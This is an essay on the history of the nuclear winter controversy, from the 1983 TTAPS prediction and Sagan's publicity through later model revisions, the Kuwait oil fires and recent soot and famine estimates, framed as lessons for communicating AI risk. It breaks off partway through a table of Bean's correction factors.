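# The nuclear winter controversy and its lessons for communicating AI risk

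## The 1983 prediction and how it reached the public

Nuclear winter is the severe, lasting global cooling that would follow if a nuclear war set fire to cities and other targets and the smoke blocked out the sun. Five American scientists predicted it in 1983. The best known of them, the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, presented the prediction to a mass audience nearly eight weeks before the technical paper appeared, and people still argue about whether he should have. Those who now warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence look back at the case because they are in a similar position. They describe an event that has never happened and that nobody could safely stage as a test. Their estimates rest on models and judgement, and they have to decide how much to tell the public before the specialists agree.

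### From detonation to famine

The chain of events starts when a nuclear fireball radiates enough heat to ignite roofs, timber, fuel stores and the contents of buildings over a wide area. The fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that burns a whole area at once and draws in wind from all sides. Its rising column of hot air can carry smoke far higher than an ordinary fire would.

How much smoke? Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists, set out the estimate as a product of four terms:

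smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of that fuel emitted as smoke × share of the smoke that rain does not remove at once

The second term depends on fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit of area in a target. For the outer districts of cities, the 1983 scientists assumed that 228,000 square kilometres would burn, that the fires would consume 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre, that 4.5% of this fuel would become smoke, and that 75% of the smoke would survive the rain. That gives about 115 teragrams (Tg) of smoke, or 115 million tonnes. City centres added 14 Tg and forests 81 Tg. Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. When Levi and Rothman let each term vary over the range they thought reasonable, the total ran from 4 to 318 Tg. In *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) still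 treat how much burns and how much soot rises as the disputed quantities.

Soot, the dark part of smoke, causes most of the darkness and cooling. It absorbs sunlight but lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape, the reverse of the greenhouse effect. The fraction of light that gets through a smoke layer is e^(−τ), where τ is the layer's optical depth, a measure of how much absorbing and scattering matter lies in the beam's path. The 1983 smoke, spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, had an optical depth for absorption of about 1.6. Absorption alone would let about a fifth of a vertical beam reach the ground, and scattering and a low sun would reduce that further. With half the smoke, nearly half the beam would get through, so a modest error in the smoke estimate makes a large difference to the darkness.

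Rain normally clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Soot can get there by lofting, in which sunlight warms the soot, the soot warms the air around it, and the air rises and carries the soot up. Levi and Rothman describe a simulation that started with 170 Tg of smoke a few kilometres up in July. After 20 days, the amount of smoke remaining was ten times that of an otherwise similar tracer that absorbed no light.

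As the ground cools, crops fail long before anything like an ice age sets in. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan noted that the 1815 eruption of Tambora lowered the average global temperature by only about 1°C but still gave Europe and America a "year without a summer". He wrote that a fall of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and corn production in the United States even if every farm and railway survived. Cities stock about a week's food. Countries far from the fighting would also go hungry, because most of the world's grain exports come from the northern mid-latitudes.

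### What TTAPS calculated

Before 1982, researchers had concentrated on dust. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1975 that a nuclear war's effect on climate would probably stay within normal variation. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), the Dutch atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen, who had recently been sampling smoke from forest clearance in Brazil, thought the panel had not taken full account of fires. He and the chemist John Birks worked out what would happen if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. In their 1982 article, quoted at AZ Quotes, they estimated that the fires would reduce noon sunlight by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred.

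Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated how the darkness would affect temperature. The group and its paper are usually called TTAPS, after their surname initials. They adapted methods they had used to study volcanic dust and the great Martian dust storm of 1971, during which the planet's surface cooled while its upper air warmed. In *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) ran several dozen war scenarios through a one-dimensional model, which represented the whole hemisphere as a single vertical column of air. Light and heat could move only up and down. The model assumed that smoke spread evenly over the hemisphere the moment the war began. It had no oceans, and it used yearly average sunlight, so it had no seasons. The group itself estimated that including oceans would make the temperature drop about 30% smaller in mid-continent and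 70% smaller near coasts.

The baseline war in *Nuclear winter* used 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT) in 10,400 explosions. A fifth of the yield fell on cities and industry, and the rest on military targets. For wars of several thousand megatons, the paper's abstract gives average light levels as low as a few percent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25°C. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* later misreported those temperatures as the size of the drop, which was 30°C or more. Smoke caused the cooling, and dust prolonged it. Later models that included oceans and moving air gave much milder cooling.

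An obvious objection was that hundreds of megatons of atmospheric tests had produced no such effect. Sagan answered that the tests were spread over many years and took place over desert, tundra and coral atolls, where they set no fires.

The result that drew the most attention came from a small-war scenario, in which 1,000 warheads with a combined yield of 100 megatons exploded over city centres and land temperatures fell below freezing for months. The attack had 2% of the baseline scenario's explosive power but produced 60% as much smoke. Levi and Rothman traced this to the inputs. For this case alone, TTAPS had doubled the fuel loading, doubled the share of each city that counted as its centre, and more than doubled the net smoke emission. Together, these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline parameters would have. Levi and Rothman estimated that producing that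 much smoke would require burning the centres of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

### The order of events

Almost a hundred scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 22–26 April 1983, where a group of 40 biologists also considered how the cold and dark would affect living things. That month, the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public-relations agency, Porter & Novelli. The campaign cost $100,000, according to *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile 1985 article in the magazine Reason. The article's hostility is no reason to doubt the figure, which came from an interview with the agency's chairman.

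On Sunday 30 October, the newspaper supplement *Parade* ran Sagan's (1983) cover story, *Nuclear Winter*, which described months of gloom and subfreezing temperatures. It reached more than ten million households or, by another count, twenty million readers. The conference opened in Washington the next day with some 600 people attending. Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, records that Sagan, speaking on Halloween, wished his account "were only a ghost story". Soviet scientists joined from Moscow by a 90-minute television link and reported that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. The historian Joshua Howe, in a passage reprinted in All Our Yesterdays' *October 30, 1983* (2023), judged the event less a scientific meeting than "an extended, staged press release". At least one journal editor took a similar view at the time, calling it a "media event"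 in a note attached to *The Long-term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, a commentary on the conference.

*Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, together with a companion paper by the biologists. Other scientists had gone over the work in April, and *Science* had accepted it before the publicity began. But outsiders could not yet read the paper, so a physicist who doubted a number in *Parade* had to wait 54 days to see the published assumptions behind it.

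The campaign also tied the prediction to Sagan. David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, has written that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper. His colleagues still needed his standing. Three of them worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Smithsonian magazine reports that the center's director was terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration until Sagan talked him out of his objections.

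### One result in three wordings

Sagan put his name to all three of the texts below, and all three rest on the same calculations.

| | Turco and colleagues, *Science* abstract | Sagan, *Parade* | Sagan, *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Results are "necessarily imprecise" | "There are still arguments on points of detail" | Calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications" |
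| Threshold | "may be very low", about 100 megatons over major cities | "is very low" | "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads" |
| Extinction | "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species" | "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species" | "a real danger of the extinction of humanity" |

The *Science* abstract attributes the imprecision to the range of possible wars and the uncertainty in physical parameters. In *Parade*, Sagan acknowledged that the group might have left something out and that the effects might be more modest. But he immediately added that past experience made further harmful effects likely, which turned the doubt into another reason for alarm. Two details in the article also went beyond the model, which was a column of air with no longitude, latitude or seasons. Sagan told readers that the work involved figuring out how the particles "spread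 in longitude and latitude", and that the freeze would come "even for a summer war".

Sagan was far more candid in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. He wrote that the calculations neglected sideways spreading, that air circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30%, and that other omitted effects might prolong it. In a note under a table, he disclosed that 3.3% of the burned material was assumed to rise as smoke in the 100-megaton case, compared with 1.1% for city centres in the baseline. *Parade*, which had by far the larger readership, mentioned that winds would thin the northern clouds and that the cold might last longer than calculated, but it gave neither the 30% figure nor the smoke assumptions.

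The threshold also changed from a yield in *Science* to a number of warheads in *Foreign Affairs*, which readers could compare with the size of an arsenal. The yield had been hedged with "may" and applied to attacks on city centres. Sagan called the number of warheads crude and wrote that its boundaries were less certain than his chart showed. But the chart marked a "Doomsday Threshold", and he wrote that the United States had crossed it around 1953 and the Soviet Union about 1966. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, a report on the Washington conference published before the essay, had already given Sagan's threshold as a rounder 1,000 warheads, the most the world "could conceivably survive".

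The word "extinction" does not occur in the TTAPS abstract. It came from the biologists, who wrote that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". That wording conveys little about how likely extinction was. A "real possibility" sounds more like a finding, and a "real danger" even more so, but no new calculation supported the stronger words.

### Sagan's case for speaking

Sagan opened the *Foreign Affairs* essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions, to be taken seriously, need higher standards of evidence than claims where less is at stake. He believed TTAPS had met that standard. Other groups had made half a dozen confirming calculations, and a National Academy panel had come to similar conclusions. These results supported TTAPS, but less broadly than they appeared to. The other climate models of the time, as Levi and Rothman point out, started from about the same quantity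 of soot or more, and the Academy assumed a similar war. The results therefore tested whether that much smoke would cool the climate, but did much less to check how much smoke the bombs would produce, which was the most uncertain step.

Sagan also held that on so serious a matter "it is wise to contemplate the worst", provided its probability is not extremely small. The two principles can conflict, but they are compatible if the rule governs what a scientist asserts and the precaution governs what a government does. Physicists had faced the same problem in 1939. Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would work and prepare for it. In *Parade*, Sagan asked which approach was conservative when billions of lives were at stake, and he sided with Szilard. The problem is that he took Szilard's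 approach to describing the evidence as well as to advising on policy.

He chose not to wait partly because nobody could settle the question by experiment, "at least not more than once", so proof would never arrive. He also argued that experts had repeatedly underestimated the effects of nuclear weapons, as with the 1954 Bravo test, which had about twice the expected yield and dropped fallout on inhabited islands, and that leaders had been making nuclear decisions since 1945 without knowing of the danger. In a film from the period, excerpted by Retro Report, he granted that everyone might have made a serious mistake in the calculations, "but I wouldn't want to bet my life on it."

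His strategic argument also depended on publicity. A disabling first strike on land targets would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, which was near or over the threshold for nuclear winter. The attacker's country would then freeze too, even if the victim never fired back. This prospect could deter an attack only if leaders on both sides knew about it.

On this basis he argued for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Shelters, he argued, could not protect the rest of the world. Missile defences would let some warheads through, and with some 18,000 strategic warheads, even 5% might be enough to cause the catastrophe. A treaty against targeting cities would be impossible to verify. Only arsenals below the threshold would make the catastrophe impossible whatever leaders or machines did. Getting there required a reduction of more than 90%, which he thought would still leave enough weapons for deterrence.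 He also counted the unborn. If humanity could otherwise last ten million years, extinction would prevent some 500 trillion future lives, a million times the number of deaths in a war that killed hundreds of millions.

People could argue for fewer weapons without invoking nuclear winter, but the argument for that particular ceiling depended on a low threshold for it. The most striking evidence for a low threshold was the 100-megaton attack scenario, which used specially chosen assumptions about smoke. Time magazine reported the first doubts within days of the conference. Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, called the projections "premature", and his associates at the Livermore weapons laboratory thought they might be two or three times too severe.

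## Revision, accusation and the Kuwait oil fires, 1984 to 1991

Later work on the average cooling over land supported the early doubts at Livermore fairly well. Much of the reduction in estimated cooling came from including what the TTAPS model had left out.

### What better models did to the numbers

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, published its report in December 1984. Its committee assumed a 6,500-megaton war that started about 1,000 urban mass fires and spread 180 Tg of smoke between 30° and 70° north. According to *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, a chapter of the report, light in that belt would stay below about a tenth of its clear-sky level for some two weeks. Moderate errors in the quantity of smoke hardly changed this result, because a layer with an optical depth of 2, including scattering and absorption, already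 blocks most of the sunlight and extra smoke cannot block much more. But the darkness and cooling shrink quickly once the total falls below 40 or 50 Tg, and Levi and Rothman considered values as low as 4 Tg reasonable.

SCOPE, an environmental committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, followed with two volumes dated 1985 and 1986. Richard Turco (1986) wrote in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* that the Research Council and SCOPE reviews, and a Canadian one, had found nuclear winter "a clear possibility". The reviews were less independent than they appear. The Research Council took its light levels from the TTAPS group's one-dimensional model, and Turco, Ackerman and Crutzen wrote SCOPE's volume on physical effects with three others.

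Three-dimensional models gave milder average cooling for several reasons. Oceans store enough heat to keep warming the air that blows over the continents after sunlight dims. Land in July starts warm, so it may stay above freezing even after a large drop, while in January there is little sunlight to lose. Gaps in the smoke raise the average amount of light reaching the ground because light falls off exponentially with the smoke's thickness. A uniform layer with an absorption depth of 2 lets through about 14% of a vertical beam. If the same smoke gathers over half the area and leaves the other half clear, the average rises to about 51%.

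The effect of rain is harder to assess. The reviews assumed that rain would wash out 30 to 50% of the smoke at once, which Turco thought reasonable, though he conceded that nobody knew the true fraction. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), a US Air Force review, describes five simulations of a burning city in which rain mostly removed less than 5% of the smoke. Better physics did not always make the forecast milder. When Malone and colleagues (1986) included lofting in a global model, the smoke that escaped the early rain stayed in the atmosphere far longer, particularly in July.

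Estimates of the available fuel also changed. Forest fires had supplied more than a third of the smoke in the TTAPS study. In 1985 the researchers Small and Bush estimated that the fuel likely to burn around rural targets was a tenth to a hundredth of earlier figures, and SCOPE then raised their estimate about tenfold. Turco replied that cities and industry were the main source of smoke anyway.

The best-known revision came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Early three-dimensional simulations, published in 1984, had held a dense smoke layer in place for one to three weeks, and temperatures in the interiors of the northern continents fell well below freezing in any season. Later simulations let the smoke move, thin and rain out. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better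 name for the likely result. Russell Seitz (1986) attacked the theory in the Wall Street Journal. His article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, quoted Thompson and Schneider's judgement that the theory's "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had "a vanishingly low level of probability".

TTAPS published their own revision, *Climate and Smoke*, in *Science* in January 1990. They accepted the milder average cooling of the three-dimensional models but maintained that the effects would still be severe. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, groups that paper with other work of the early 1990s that used longer simulations and added interactive oceans.

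| Source of the estimate | What the models included | Cooling over land |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | One column of air, no oceans or seasons | 30°C or more, to between −15 and −25°C |
| Global models of 1985–86, as surveyed by Turco | Winds, oceans and seasons | Up to 35°C within a week, in the summer half of the year |
| Schneider in February 1986, as reported by Seitz | Smoke that moves and rains out | July temperatures in mid-America of about 10°C or more |
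| Early 1990s, as reviewed by Scouras and colleagues | Longer runs, atmosphere linked to ocean | 10 to 20°C on average |

Turco's 35°C is a maximum, while the last row gives an average, so the two are not directly comparable. Turco also argued that the new temperature drops were "very similar" to those of 1983. He explained in a footnote that the comparison allowed for the oceans and for normal seasonal temperatures, but those were the same factors that the revision had corrected for.

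Still, "autumn" sounds milder than the cooling it referred to. July in the middle of the United States normally averages about 25°C, so Schneider's figure implies a drop of up to 15°C, enough by Sagan's estimate to end American wheat and corn production.

Brian Martin, a social scientist who published a study of the dispute in 1988, records that Thompson and Schneider resisted any reading of their article as a rejection of the basic theory. They and SCOPE did, however, discount or qualify the sharp threshold on which Sagan had built his case for cutting arsenals. The argument for human extinction had been thin from the start. Martin points out that the biologists raised the possibility in their summary and conclusion but never discussed it in the body of their paper. They also did not consider counterexamples such as Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep.

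The claim that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests across the hemisphere survived. So did its most important consequence, SCOPE's main conclusion that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it.

### The charges against the authors

Critics accused TTAPS of getting the numbers wrong, publicizing them before other scientists could read them, and distorting the science to promote disarmament. Each accusation needs its own assessment, because critics could be right about the publicity even if they were wrong about the physics.

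Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made all three. On the numbers, he mocked the TTAPS planet as "a featureless, bone-dry billiard ball" under constant weak sunlight, which was a fair description of the model. His account of its reliability was much weaker. He compared its assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, but an assumed smoke fraction can be too high or too low, and errors in different terms can cancel. He also wrote that the worst effects had shrunk to temperatures milder than the cool months in Palm Beach, a claim that the models of the early 1990s contradict.

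The Air Force scientists had visited four research centres in March 1984 to ask specialists about the work. According to Muench and colleagues, the specialists seemed to agree unanimously that the modellers had been "very responsible" and had chosen middle values where data were scarce. That supports the assumptions for the baseline war, but not those for the 100-megaton case, for which TTAPS had raised the smoke assumptions. Martin also argues that the group's scenarios differed enormously in explosive power but mostly produced enough smoke for a nuclear winter, which made the outcome look less sensitive to the choice of targets than it was.

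George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to how the science reached the public. Seitz quotes him as calling nuclear winter the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public" in his memory. Rathjens chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, so he was hard to dismiss as a hawk. Martin uses an article that Rathjens co-wrote to illustrate a disagreement about the burden of proof. The theory's proponents thought they had to show only that the worst cases were possible, while critics wanted them to establish the most likely outcome with high confidence. Either standard is defensible, but readers need to know which one a forecast is meant to satisfy, and the *Parade* article did little to make that clear.

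The complaint about publicity has the best evidence behind it. Seitz pointed out that even the *Science* paper left out 136 pages of supporting data, which it cited only as "in preparation". He also found an error in Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* essay, which quoted a passage from the biologists' forthcoming paper saying that almost any realistic superpower war was likely to cause an extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. The published paper did not contain the passage, which Seitz says failed peer review. Sagan could not have made this mistake if he had worked from the final text.

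TTAPS replied in the Wall Street Journal that their work had passed peer review and that other studies had confirmed it. They also attacked Seitz personally. Turco called him a stock investment consultant who was "dabbling in atmospheric physics" and had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found that Seitz had been the main author of peer-reviewed work and had formerly been director of technology assessment at an investment firm.

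Martin then wrote to the eminent scientists whom Seitz had quoted against the theory. Jonathan Katz confirmed saying "humbug", Freeman Dyson did not believe he had made the remark attributed to him, and Richard Feynman could not remember whether he had made his. Seitz had quoted Victor Weisskopf as calling the science "terrible". Weisskopf thought he might have said "unreliable", and he considered nuclear winter plausible but unproved.

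This exercise also reflects poorly on TTAPS. Seitz had reported, on the authority of Kosta Tsipis of MIT, that a Soviet scientist ridiculed the models at the closed meeting of April 1983. TTAPS answered that Tsipis "flatly denies the whole thing". But in a memo, Tsipis recalled a Soviet scientist objecting to such models during a discussion of the one-dimensional calculation, and said he thought Seitz had wrongly applied the objection to three-dimensional ones. He and Sagan agreed on a simplified denial because they thought newspaper readers would struggle with the distinction, and the printed letter simplified it further.

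The harshest criticism of the politics surrounding the research came from the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* in January 1986 that it had become notorious for "its lack of scientific integrity". Seitz credited the line to the journal, but *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog, attributes it to Emanuel. Teller had argued in *Nature* in 1984 that using speculative theories of worldwide destruction to call for political action served neither the reputation of science nor calm political thought.

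In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found that some of the opposition came from people defending weapons programmes, particularly the circle around the George C. Marshall Institute, founded in 1984 to support Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan. This fits Teller, who championed missile defence, but not Rathjens. Neither the critics' politics nor Sagan's views on disarmament can show whether the model or the criticisms of it are correct. Scouras and colleagues conclude that on both sides, people's positions on nuclear winter track their positions on nuclear weapons.

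A 1983 internal study from Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no motive to invent an argument for disarmament, counts against the idea that politics produced the result. Scientists there estimated that a full-scale war would cut light at the surface by 90% or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. The study became public only decades later.

### The smoke over Kuwait

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to blow up its oil wells. On 10 January 1991, *Nature* reported calculations by Paul Crutzen in which smoke from burning wells covered half the Northern Hemisphere and cooled the ground beneath it by 5 to 10°C after 100 days. Newspapers that month carried similar warnings from Sagan, Turco and others, who expected effects like those of nuclear winter if 300 to 500 wells burned for a few months.

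Sagan repeated the warning on ABC News's *Nightline*. He said that smoke could reach the stratosphere and affect South Asia and perhaps the whole hemisphere, and he compared the probable effect to that of the Tambora eruption. His opponent, the physicist S. Fred Singer, expected the smoke to rise about 900 metres and be washed out by rain within three to five days.

The retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 wells, which more than met the condition in the January warnings. Crews capped the last one on 6 November. Research aircraft found that the smoke generally rose to about 3,000 metres and occasionally to 6,000, well below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13,000 metres over Kuwait. Both men were wrong about the height. At their peak, the fires blocked 75 to 80% of the sunlight beneath the smoke, but they affected the weather only within the Gulf region, so Singer was closer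 on the outcome.

Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke published airborne measurements in 1992 and estimated that the Kuwait fires emitted 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, 300 days of burning would produce about 1 Tg. In the Research Council's war scenario, 180 Tg of smoke, only part of it soot, would be produced within days.

The smoke stayed low partly because the heat was spread among hundreds of separate fires, none of which could drive a column of air upward as a burning city might. The oil also burned efficiently, turning about 96% of the burned carbon into carbon dioxide. Only about a tenth of the fires gave off pure black smoke. Many gave off grey or white smoke, which absorbs less sunlight and so rises less. The smoke particles readily took up water and formed cloud droplets, which removed them from the air fairly quickly.

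The Kuwait fires therefore tested only part of the nuclear winter theory, and they are weak evidence about burning cities. They confirmed that thick smoke darkens and cools the land below. They did not support the idea that sunlight would lift smoke from the lower atmosphere into the stratosphere, at least for smoke as thin and pale as this. They could not test what happens when a firestorm injects black smoke at eight or ten kilometres, because there was no firestorm.

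The Kuwait fires are stronger evidence about the forecasters than about nuclear winter itself. Sagan and his colleagues had thought the fires were similar enough to nuclear winter to base a public warning on the comparison. If the smoke had reached the stratosphere, they would reasonably have claimed it as support, so they had to accept some loss of credibility when it did not.

In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan used his forecast about the Kuwait oil fires as an example of his own mistakes. He wrote that noon was pitch black and temperatures over the Gulf dropped by 4 to 6°C, but that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared". He added that he had not stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were. The same criticism applies to his *Parade* article, published eight years before the forecast.

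### Whether the warning lost its credibility

Some scientists did lose confidence in the people making the case, as the remarks of Emanuel and Rathjens show, but this doesn't establish that the affair damaged trust in science generally. The evidence for that larger claim is mostly statements by critics, who were not neutral judges of their own influence.

The US government did not dismiss the theory either. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to assess it, and the department replied in March 1985 that the possible effects on climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. It rejected any suggestion that fear of these effects would restrain the Soviet Union and allow the United States to relax its deterrent. The department treated the danger as a reason to continue its existing policy. Sagan had called rapid cuts in the arsenals an "apparently inescapable conclusion",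 but the department avoided that conclusion without denying the science.

Other governments did much the same. Reagan cited nuclear winter to support missile defence, and Soviet officials used it to argue against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. According to Martin, Australia's government reasoned that the country would gain nothing by removing American bases, since a nuclear winter would harm everyone. Al Gore was sympathetic, but the 2016 blog post quotes him telling a symposium that the hypothesis was "too uncertain to justify changing strategic doctrine".

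The case that nuclear winter influenced policy rests mainly on what Reagan and Gorbachev said. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war could have no victor, and he mentioned the year without a summer. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Martin thought in 1988 that Soviet scientists close to Gorbachev had used the theory to shape disarmament proposals. By contrast, the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign of any effect on Soviet strategy or civil defence, but he testified before Gorbachev took power, so his testimony does not settle the matter.

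Gorbachev was the best-placed witness, but he was speaking long after the event, and a leader may sincerely cite a finding that only confirmed what he already wanted to do. The American Institute of Physics judges that the warnings probably influenced some policymakers, but Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the warnings significantly affected the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

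The same review gives the end of the Cold War as the first reason interest faded. Once a large nuclear war seemed unlikely, governments moved their research money elsewhere. The review also lists impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science with politics, and uncertainties that research had failed to resolve, but not the Kuwait oil fires. According to the review, politicisation gave officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the findings.

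The dates complicate that ranking. By the review's count, publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved and the Kuwaiti wells burned. The end of the Cold War can explain why research almost stopped after 1993, but not the earlier, steeper decline. The criticism of 1986 may have caused that decline, or the main calculations may simply have been done.

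## The renewed dispute and the effective altruism estimates, 2007 to 2026

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Brian Toon and Richard Turco of the TTAPS group joined the climatologist Alan Robock and others to study a much smaller war. In their scenario, India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs over each other's cities, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb (15 kilotons). They estimated that the fires would put about 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, enough to cool the Earth's surface by 1 to 2°C. The same year, Robock and two colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war between the United States and Russia. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) quotes their conclusion that it could cause cooling "as large or larger" than that of 18,000 years ago, in the coldest part of the last ice age.

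In 2008 Toon, Robock and Turco estimated that a war with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each would send 180 teragrams (Tg) of soot into the atmosphere. Their group's later simulations of a war that size use 150 Tg. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues calculated that more than five billion people could die after such a war, assuming that international food trade stopped and farmers did not move their crops to warmer places.

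### How much soot reaches the stratosphere

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the same 100 explosions in India and Pakistan and found that about 0.2 Tg of soot reached the stratosphere, a twenty-fifth of the earlier estimate. The two groups differed by only a factor of two on how much soot the fires would produce, with Toon's group estimating roughly 6 Tg and Reisner's 3.2 Tg. The rest of the gap, a factor of about 13, came from the share of soot that rises high enough to stay aloft. Toon's group assumed that rain would remove a fifth of the soot at once and the other 80% would reach the stratosphere, compared with about 6% in the Los Alamos simulations.

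Robock objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong kind of city. Their simulation used a fuel loading of about 1 gram per square centimetre, taken from a suburb of Atlanta with large gardens and a golf course, whereas Toon's group had used 28 to 35 grams, with wartime Hamburg as a guide. The Los Alamos team then tried 72 grams. Soot production rose only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen, and the share reaching the stratosphere stayed near 6%. These simulations covered 40 minutes, though Hiroshima burned for hours. Reisner's group argued that light materials burn first and that most of the soot that matters for climate rises early.

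At Livermore, Wagman and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of fuel that burned instead of trying to estimate it. Little soot reached the stratosphere when 1 gram per square centimetre burned, but a significant amount did at about 5 grams or more. Above 16 grams, they estimated that the shock to the climate would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in the work of Toon and Robock. But they assumed that each fire would burn like the one at Hiroshima, so their results cannot show how often firestorms would form.

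The groups disagree much less about how soot affects the climate once it reaches the stratosphere. Los Alamos and Robock's group used the same climate model, and nobody in the dispute doubts that 50 Tg of soot there would cause severe cooling.

### Rodriguez's estimate for a war between the United States and Russia

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, wanted to know whether nuclear war could end humanity. Luisa Rodriguez studied the question in 2019 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, and published her work on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most nuclear winter research dated from the Cold War, and she thought the arsenals and war plans of that period were a poor guide to a present-day war.

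Her main change concerned targeting. She expected both countries to begin with counterforce attacks, on military targets, using about 1,300 American weapons (90% interval 670 to 1,700) and 1,100 Russian ones (750 to 1,200). She was less sure that they would make countervalue attacks, on cities and industry, and put the chance at 7% to 81% for Russia and 5% to 59% for the United States. She thought most countervalue attacks would stop at 20 weapons or fewer, but some would escalate to hundreds.

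Targeting matters because the land around missile silos and remote bases carries only 0.03 to 0.55 grams of burnable material per square centimetre, while she used 18 grams for American cities and 12 for Russian ones. An American strike on remote Russian targets would therefore produce at most 2.5 Tg of soot, even with more than a thousand weapons. But Washington and Moscow are also military targets, because the leaders who command the weapons are there, and some bases are close to towns. With those included, her counterforce total came to about 9 Tg (7 to 12). An American attack on Russian cities would add about 49 Tg (21 to 120), and a Russian attack on American cities about 20 Tg (6 to 53).

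Rodriguez first estimated 20 Tg of soot, with a 90% interval of 7.9 to 39, weighting the attacks on cities by their probability. After readers sent comments, she published a correction in December 2019. She fixed three typing errors in her formulas and stopped cutting off the upper end of the range for the number of weapons. She also allowed for several bombs on one large city and for soot from towns near military targets. The estimate rose to 30 Tg (14 to 66), and the chance of passing 50 Tg, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, rose from just under 1% to about 11%. That chance mattered most for extinction, and it grew much more than the central estimate because it depended on the upper tail.

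The chance that an actual war would produce more than 50 Tg of soot may also be well above Rodriguez's 11%. She multiplied the soot from burning cities by the probability that anyone would attack them, so her interval describes an average over wars in which cities burn and wars in which they do not. Few real wars would be near that average, because by her figures a war confined to military targets would produce about 9 Tg, and one in which the United States also attacked Russian cities would produce about 58 Tg. She thought the chance of such an attack could be as high as 59%.

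She then estimated the famine that the soot would cause. She fitted curves to the published climate results and found that the growing season would shrink by 21 to 44% in Iowa and 14 to 48% in Ukraine. Only a few studies had linked soot to deaths, so she used her judgement to draw an S-shaped curve through their results. This gave an estimate of 5.5 billion famine deaths, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 7.5 billion. She called this part of the work "extremely speculative".

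Rodriguez's estimate of 5.5 billion deaths from famine assumes that the United States and Russia fight a nuclear war. It also assumes that the research of Toon, Robock and their colleagues is right about how much soot burning cities send up and how that soot affects the climate. Rodriguez said that she took the criticisms of that research very seriously and that allowing for them could shrink the expected harm substantially. Quoting 5.5 billion as the expected toll of a nuclear war leaves out her second assumption.

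### Bean's factor of 191

The pseudonymous blogger Bean (2022) attacked the research that Rodriguez had taken as given in *Nuclear Winter*, a post on the military blog Naval Gazing. Rodriguez had adopted Toon and Robock's estimates of soot per bomb and departed from them mainly on targeting, but Bean thought she had concluded that they overestimated the soot.

Bean listed six places where he thought the 2008 estimate was too high, and gave each a correction factor.

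| What Bean corrected | His factor | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Too many warheads | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Targets chosen for how well they burn | 2 | 2 |
| Hiroshima used as the typical fire, though Nagasaki burned a quarter of the area | 2 | 2 |
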